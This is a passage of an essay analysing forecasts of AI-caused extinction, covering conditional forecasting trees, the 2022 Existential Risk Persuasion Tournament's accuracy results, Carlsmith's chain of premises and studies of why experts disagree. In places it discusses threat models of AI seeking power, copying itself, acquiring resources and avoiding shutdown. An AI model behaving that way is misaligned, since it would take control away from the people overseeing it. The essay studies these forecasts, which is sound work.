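If she had said 10% beforehand, at least one of her numbers must be wrong. Comparing them reveals the inconsistency without waiting for any outcome, but it can't show which number to change.

Trees can have several levels. One of Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's asks whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030, then whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, and then whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. They contrast it with a useless tree that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. They measure how useful a question is with what they call the Evidence Ratio:

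Evidence Ratio = gap between the average forecasts with and without the event / (typical disagreement between forecasters + a small constant)

Suppose forecasters put extinction at 6% on average if an event happens and 2% if it doesn't, and their forecasts typically differ from the average by 2 points. Ignoring the constant, the ratio is the 4-point gap divided by 2 points, or 2. For an event unrelated to extinction, such as the result of a Red Sox game, the ratio should be close to zero. The ratio is high when forecasters agree that an event matters, but they could all be wrong.

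The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on extinction by AI, which it defined as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change the probability they gave to extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is high if the event is reasonably likely and would change people's probabilities of extinction a lot.

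Nine of the 13 interview questions tested scored higher than all ten popular AI questions taken from forecasting websites for comparison. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, provided only about 6% of the greatest possible value. The best popular question provided less than 0.3%. These forecasters apparently expected to learn little about extinction from any single event before it.

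Experts and superforecasters also seemed to disagree about which events matter. The superforecasters put more weight on concrete harm caused by AI, while the experts put more on how capable AI becomes and whether developers can make it do what people intend. With so few participants, this is weak evidence. The groups also differed in their concern about AI as well as in forecasting skill, with the experts very worried and the superforecasters relatively sceptical.

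It can even be unclear whether an event makes extinction more or less likely. The experts answering one question thought extinction would be more likely if, by 2030, AI systems took away many people's access to money, voting or movement. A commenter objected that such a shock could reduce the risk by making governments take the danger seriously. The institute replied that, in another of its studies, people worried about AI said they would lower their estimates after an escalating series of AI disasters, mostly for that reason. It also warned that only four to six experts had answered each question. An organiser who treated every AI disaster as support for Alice would therefore sometimes improve her score when it should worsen.

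Trees may be more useful for finding out why people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of someone else's tree and filling in one's own probabilities. Bob could do this with Alice's tree to find out whether they disagree about how likely a disaster is or about what would follow from it.

Several of the most informative questions, and the question about extinction itself, have been open to the public since August 2024 in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The institute also suggests checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their credences as they said they would. This test compares each person's new credence with their own earlier answers, so someone who starts at 0.1% and someone who starts at 50% could both pass.

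## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest anyone has come to testing whether good short-range forecasters give higher or lower probabilities of extinction than other forecasters. From June to October 2022, 169 people gave probabilities for events that might happen within a few years and for human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the first accuracy results in 2025.

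### Participants, questions and prizes

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to the tournament's full report, 32 of the 80 experts worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mistakenly swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement unusually concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that three superforecasters had told him they didn't want to take part because they didn't take the risks seriously. He also thought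 that some of the most worried experts might have been too busy working on the risks to take part. Both kinds of refusal would have made the two groups look more alike than they really are.

The institute counts 172 questions. Matt Clancy counts 59 in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), probably because he counts a question about several dates only once. Every participant had to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also had to answer a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, and could answer the rest.

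The forecasters worked in four stages.

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts could try to persuade each other before revising again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final revisions.

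Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. The organisers gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their explanations most useful. They promised further prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and used reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers would come too late for this.

### The estimates

The table shows the median probabilities for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

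| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. A gap that large can change practical conclusions. When Clancy weighed the benefits of faster science against its dangers, his results depended heavily on which group's estimates he used.

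The two groups agreed about natural causes, such as asteroids. Karger took this as a sign that the experts weren't simply exaggerating every danger. But scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups had about the same frequency to start from. For AI they had to choose their own comparisons, and their agreement about asteroids doesn't show which group chose better.

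Forecasts also varied a lot within each group, which the medians don't show. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was one in a million, but one of them initially said 21.9%. People who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so their AI forecasts may partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

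A commenter on the summary of the AI results points to much higher estimates from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who have done very well in competitions. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover might not kill anyone, so we can't compare this directly with the superforecasters' 2.1% for a catastrophe, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Bob can't settle his argument with Alice by asking her to defer to the best forecasters, because those forecasters also disagree with each other.

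### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence for what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because no score would embarrass them if they were wrong. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones.

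An unbiased forecaster could also produce that pattern. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it is much more capable than people, and very dangerous afterwards, would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The discussions may also have been too poor to persuade anyone. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. They knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Better discussions might have helped a little, but a smaller follow-up study with much longer discussions also produced very little agreement.

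### The first scores

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 questions, covering AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

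This result is surprising for anyone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, would trust forecasting experts over AI experts because of earlier research. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found few studies that compared the two groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. It also calls the popular claim that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30% a misconception.

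Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. We can't use the no-change rule's success to support a very low probability of extinction, because always predicting "no" can score well without any skill, as with Finley's tornadoes. Extrapolating a trend in AI capabilities could imply a very different future, but neither rule predicts what would happen to people in it.

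### No link between accuracy and views of extinction

The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower probabilities to long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so Bob could not use them to argue that people with better judgement worry less.

The tournament could easily have missed a real link, because in a sample of 169 people, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. If the analysis included only the roughly 111 people who finished, that margin would be about 0.19.

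Measurement error makes a link even harder to detect. Suppose the institute scored everyone again on a similar set of questions. The correlation between the old and new scores is the reliability of the scores, and it falls as luck has more influence. The correlation that researchers see is then smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of credences)

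Nobody has published these reliabilities, so the figures here are assumptions. A reliability of 0.3 for the accuracy scores seems reasonable, because it usually takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and there were only 38. Participants also answered different selections, and one surprise in AI could affect several questions at once. Credences were probably much more reliable, say 0.9, since people barely changed them in four months. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as:

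0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.16

The next table shows how often a tournament with 169 people would find a statistically significant result under these assumptions.

| True correlation | Expected observed correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 93% |

So the tournament would probably have detected a strong link, but had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate one. Even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.3 in either direction.

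Better measurement might not have helped, because people who disagreed about extinction often agreed about the near future. Before the questions resolved, the organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median short-range forecasts hardly differed. Karger therefore expected the accuracy results to provide little evidence about who was right.

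A correlation can also miss convergence among accurate forecasters. Suppose the most accurate forecasters all put the probability of extinction between 1% and 3%, while the least accurate gave estimates ranging from almost zero to 50%. If the high and low estimates in the second group balanced out, the correlation between accuracy and estimated probability could be zero. To detect this convergence, researchers would have to compare the spread of estimates among accurate and inaccurate forecasters, as well as the medians.

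Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about extinction, not whether they are right. The lack of a correlation doesn't show that their skill fails to carry over to extinction, because any advantage they have may be too small to detect in this sample.

One early measure favoured lower estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction. A simpler explanation than Bob's is that people often assume others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. If most participants gave low probabilities, someone who also gave a low one could predict the others well without knowing more about AI.

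### Too slow on AI, too fast on clean energy

The largest errors were about AI. Participants forecast results on three tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems performed at that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

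| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both groups may also have underestimated spending. The superforecasters predicted that the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 would cost about $35 million, and the experts predicted about $65 million. In September 2024, Karger expected both forecasts to be too low.

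If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. The product for the experts is about 65 times the product for the superforecasters, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now strongly favour the experts' picture of AI progress. But the results probably shared a cause, since language models improved faster than expected. If they amounted to a single surprise, the ratio would be closer to the ratio of the averages, about 2.5. The right ratio is probably between these two figures.

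By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

Even within one tournament, people were too cautious about one new technology and too hopeful about others. As with nuclear weapons and borders, the direction of the error depended on the subject, so correcting the AI forecasts for the error in the clean energy forecasts would have made them worse.

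The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and energy, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on energy. They also gave extinction a higher probability. This could mean that experts overestimate dramatic change in general, and that those in AI happened to choose a field where change was dramatic. But the AI and climate specialists were different people, and there were only nine climate specialists, so we can't be confident that experts share this tendency.

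### Does faster progress make extinction more likely?

Someone who underestimated AI progress might also have underestimated the danger. If very capable AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn to control it, and more years remain before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The superforecasters accepted part of this argument. Their probability of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI, or AI with comparably large economic effects, would arrive by 2070.

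We can use that answer to estimate how much their mistake about AI might matter. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, so if we treat the medians as one person's beliefs:

0.13 × 1.5% + 0.87 × (risk without AGI by 2070) = 0.38%

The risk without AGI by 2070 comes out at about 0.2%. Now suppose this person raises the chance of AGI by 2070 to 90% and changes nothing else:

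0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.2% ≈ 1.4%

The new estimate is more than three times the old one, but less than half of the AI experts' 3%. Medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It may also understate the change, because AGI in the late 2020s would leave far less time to prepare than AGI in the 2060s. Still, it suggests that the two groups disagreed about more than when AGI would arrive.

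In their other answers too, the groups were fairly close on what AI would be able to do and far apart on what would happen as a result. The superforecasters thought there was an even chance that advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, would exist by 2060, and the experts thought the same for 2046. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance to the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%. Scores on mathematics problems are much better evidence about what AI will be able to do than about what will happen as a result.

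The superforecasters' answers about AI progress were also hard to reconcile with one another. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model uses the cost of computing, spending on it and the efficiency of software to estimate when AI could transform the economy. Running the model with the superforecasters' own forecasts of these inputs gave about a 35% chance of such a transformation by 2070. The median superforecaster's direct estimate was 3.75%. They may have thought the model was wrong, since it depends on a contested assumption about how much computing power such an AI would need. But the gap shows that people's short-range forecasts may do little to constrain their beliefs about the longer term.

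There are also reasons not to raise the probability of extinction much. Karger observed that even among experts, those who expected faster growth in AI spending weren't noticeably more worried about the risk. More capable AI might help with safety research or defence as well as create dangers. And each time AI reaches a new level of capability without a disaster, people who expected one at that level should become slightly less worried.

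The errors therefore give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates somewhat, especially those whose low estimates depended on slow AI progress. Someone who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control has much less reason to raise their estimate. Likewise, if Alice already assumed that AGI would arrive by 2030, news of fast progress gives her no reason to go above 10%.

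### Later forecasts

Superforecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored AI forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

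This is some evidence that the direction of a group's error can carry over from one period to the next when the subject stays the same. But a correction for superforecasters wouldn't suit every forecaster. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Speeding up the scenario's forecasts to correct for the usual underestimate would have made them less accurate.

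The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

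The largest change came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

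The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its estimated date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

These revisions are themselves forecasts, so they can't yet show that the earlier ones were wrong. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2029 had already allowed for arrival in 2027. The November change also relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would be multiplying the rate of progress by only about 1.2.

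If a forecaster's revisions keep going in the same direction, though, she should ask whether she could have predicted them. Someone who expects to move her date earlier next month has a reason to move it now. All three of the group's revisions in 2026 were towards earlier dates. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only a weak sign of bias. The revisions also concern when AI will become very capable, and each of these forecasters still has to estimate how likely it is to kill everyone once it does.

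### What the 2030 questions can add

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including several on which superforecasters and experts disagreed more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the odds in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress should rise ninefold. If he hasn't, the odds should shift only about 9% towards the superforecasters' picture, because both groups thought he was unlikely to say it.

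Other questions are closer to the effects of AI on society. They cover labor force participation in rich countries, American companies' spending on computer research, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Participants also forecast deaths from pandemics and the use of nuclear weapons, so the results should show whether the people who were right about AI progress were also right about harm. So far, the short-range questions have mostly tested forecasts of AI progress.

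A longer record would make the accuracy scores more reliable. If the 2030 questions raised the total from 38 to 76 and were of similar quality, the reliability assumed earlier would rise from 0.3 to about 0.46. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between accuracy and views on extinction would rise from 53% to about 71%. That assumes the institute can still score all 169 people, and that those who disagree about extinction also disagree about 2030 more than they did about 2024.

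## How people arrive at probabilities of AI catastrophe

The 2030 scores may show whether accurate short-range forecasters worry more or less about extinction, but they won't show whether those forecasters used the same skill for both kinds of forecast. Perhaps the same skill couldn't serve for both, because people arrive at short-range probabilities and extinction probabilities in different ways.

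### Three ways to reach a number

Suppose Alice answers three questions.

- *Which of two German cities is larger?* She remembers a fact that usually goes with size, such as a team in the top football league, and is as confident as that cue deserves.
- *Will a certain border change within 25 years?* She finds out how often such borders have changed and adjusts the figure for what she knows about this one.
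- *Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?* She works through a chain of claims about what people will build, what goals it will have and whether anyone can stop it. Where she can't judge a claim, she relies on someone she trusts.

The argument from belief formation is that an error on quiz questions carries over to probabilities of AI catastrophe only if the same mental process produces both answers. A quiz writer can fool Alice by choosing a city for which the usual cue is misleading, and she can get a question about a border wrong by choosing a bad reference class. If she uses neither cues nor reference classes when she thinks about AI, neither mistake can affect her answer.

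How widely this argument applies depends on how we describe the process, which is the generality problem again. The description "remembering football teams" fits only the first question, while "deciding how sure to be" fits all three. It helps to look at what people do when asked about AI.

### What forecasters wrote down

Each team in the 2022 tournament wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and the Forecasting Research Institute sorted these by topic. People who gave low probabilities argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. People who gave high probabilities suggested ways it could happen, such as engineered diseases or attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

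In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the forecasters weren't using quantitative models, especially when they considered what would happen after someone built powerful AI. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally wiping out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they think forecasters are no better at it than anyone else.

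This supports the argument from belief formation, but only for part of the question. When the teams discussed how soon advanced AI would arrive, they used more familiar methods, such as extending trends and checking how earlier predictions about AI had turned out. When they discussed what AI would do once it existed, they relied much more on speculation.

One superforecaster later described initially putting the probability of extinction from natural causes at 0.01%, relying heavily on a book about existential risk. Another participant then mentioned alien invasion, and the organisers confirmed that it would count as a natural cause. The superforecaster raised the estimate to 2%, a 200-fold increase, without any new evidence about aliens.

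### Multiplying a chain of premises

Few people write down the chain of premises behind their estimate and give each one a probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is broader than extinction because it includes humanity permanently losing control of its future. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true.

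| Premise | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a version that never seeks power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks worth using | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
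| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

An error of 10 percentage points would be ordinary in a quiz. Here, making that error on every premise could put the result anywhere from 1.6% to 12.7%, a roughly eightfold range, depending on the direction of the errors.

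The product reaches either end of the range only if all six estimates are wrong in the same direction. If each estimate were equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low, independently of the others, the errors would partly cancel, and the product would usually fall between about 3% and 7%. But a person's general outlook, such as seeing the world as fragile or expecting people to cope, might bias all six estimates in the same direction.

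Correcting Carlsmith's chain of premises for overconfidence can lower or raise his estimate, depending on where we apply the correction. Suppose he were overconfident in the way that Ines was, so that we should take the square root of his odds, which moves a probability toward 50%. If we apply this to each premise and then multiply, his estimate falls from 5.1% to about 3.6%. If we apply it once to the final answer, the estimate rises to about 19%, because multiplying six moderate probabilities had produced a low one. To choose between the two results, we would have to know whether his record of overconfidence came from judgements like the single premises or from judgements like the final answer.

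The result also depends on whether a person treats catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires several things to happen. Suppose catastrophe requires six things, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. Its probability is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If survival requires six such things instead, survival has a probability of about 26% and catastrophe about 74%.

### Eight weeks of argument

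This difference came up repeatedly when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) covers it in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

The 11 "sceptical" participants were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

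| Median forecast | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
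| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups mostly disagreed about what would follow from advances in AI and how quickly. Disagreement about how clever AI will become this century doesn't seem to explain the gap. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain it either, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned group worrying less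 if nobody found such abilities.

We can't conclude from that figure that evidence hardly matters to people. Someone who now puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever raise it to 1%, because her current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. So a sceptic's expected change will always look small in percentage points. The two groups also expect very different things to happen in the 70 years between 2030 and 2100.

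The researchers concluded that some of the disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Many pointed out that many things would have to go wrong before everyone died. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, and several of them thought humanity would survive only if many things went right. One of them called these two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

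Participants didn't always predict well what would change their own minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. But six of them lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six said the reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. If people don't know what their estimates depend on, the arguments they write down may not reflect how they arrived at them.

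### Relying on other people

Nobody can check every step of an argument about AI, so people have to decide whose judgement to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would respond if certain people changed their minds by 2030. For the concerned group, one of the most informative events would be several prominent alignment researchers (people who try to make AI do what its developers intend) halving their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this wouldn't change their own estimates at all. The most informative event for the sceptics would be superforecasters becoming worried.

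The researchers think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it makes a person's probability depend partly on choosing the right people to trust, a skill that isn't tested by a quiz people take on their own.

A talk can also change people's estimates quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. In about an hour, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none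 raised them.

People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers. This may be a reasonable response to good arguments, but Griffin and Tversky would also expect it if a striking case made people surer than its reliability justified. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI-caused extinction, so we can't infer much about the public from its high starting estimates.

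Specialists seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to think that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

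Many of the less worried participants in Field's study didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one ordinary news story, and found no clear difference between the passages' effects. That counts slightly against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part.

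Even experts who agree on the facts may disagree about what causes what. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on a popular podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A general-knowledge quiz mostly tests factual premises.

### Pressures in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect that group membership inflates estimates. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably expect it to be dangerous too. They think a high "p(doom)" (probability of AI catastrophe) has become a way to show commitment to the cause within AI safety. They add that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting.

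Other pressures could lower estimates. People who expect AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, so those who work in the industry would tend to be less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that researchers' choice of career, and their belief that the technical problems are solvable, could make their estimates too low. In Field's survey, people in industry were much more likely than safety researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated. People choosing jobs that fit their views, or adopting their colleagues' views, could produce this difference, but it doesn't show which group is wrong. Very few safety researchers answered the survey, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

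In the tournament, superforecasters predicted other participants' forecasts better than experts did, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They also outnumbered the AI experts on the extinction question by about three to one, so anyone who wanted to fit in had a reason to give a low probability.

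Some people with high estimates work or have worked for companies that build AI. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several such estimates from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. A financial interest in AI should have made the first two more reluctant to give such estimates. But people willing to state these numbers publicly may not be typical of their colleagues, and we can't average the three estimates because their assumptions differ too much.

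These pressures make agreement weaker evidence for an estimate, though they don't show that the estimate is false. Ten people who all rely on one person's argument provide little more evidence than that person alone. This applies to groups of sceptics as much as to groups of worried people. A correction based on quiz answers can't remove the effect of these pressures, because people taking the quiz had no group to please.

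### The number depends on the question

People may also have no definite probability in mind until someone asks for one. In one survey, the public's median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when answers took the form "1 in X".

The format also changes how the public compares with other groups. At 2%, the public seems much more worried than superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, and nearly as worried as AI experts. At 1 in 30 million, it seems far less worried than either group. But the "1 in X" version also gave people examples of rare events, which may have caused part of the drop.

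The options on a scale matter too. The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In a 2023 survey that used similar wording without that assumption and let AI researchers type any number, the median was 5%. The audience's median was ten times as high even before the talk, but the people, date and question also differed, so it is impossible to say how much the scale contributed.

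Changing the outcome being forecast can have a similar effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, so these estimates are less alarming than they sound next to the tournament's.

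How long people spend on a question also affects their answers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group how their estimates would change if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent about 10 minutes on the question, this scenario was one of those that would worry them most, but when they spent about an hour, the median participant said it would make them less worried.

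Some of the disagreement may arise because people who are similarly worried give different probabilities. One sceptic in the collaboration called a 1% risk high. When the tournament's organisers asked where an extra $10,000 should go, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, although their probabilities of extinction differed by a factor of eight. This is only weak evidence that they were equally worried, because they may have favoured AI on the grounds that other risks already received enough money.

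### What the three processes share

The argument from belief formation is stronger against carrying over the size of a correction than against carrying over its direction, because some sources of error can affect all three processes. For example, people can overlook reasons against their answers whether they are thinking about cities, borders or AI.

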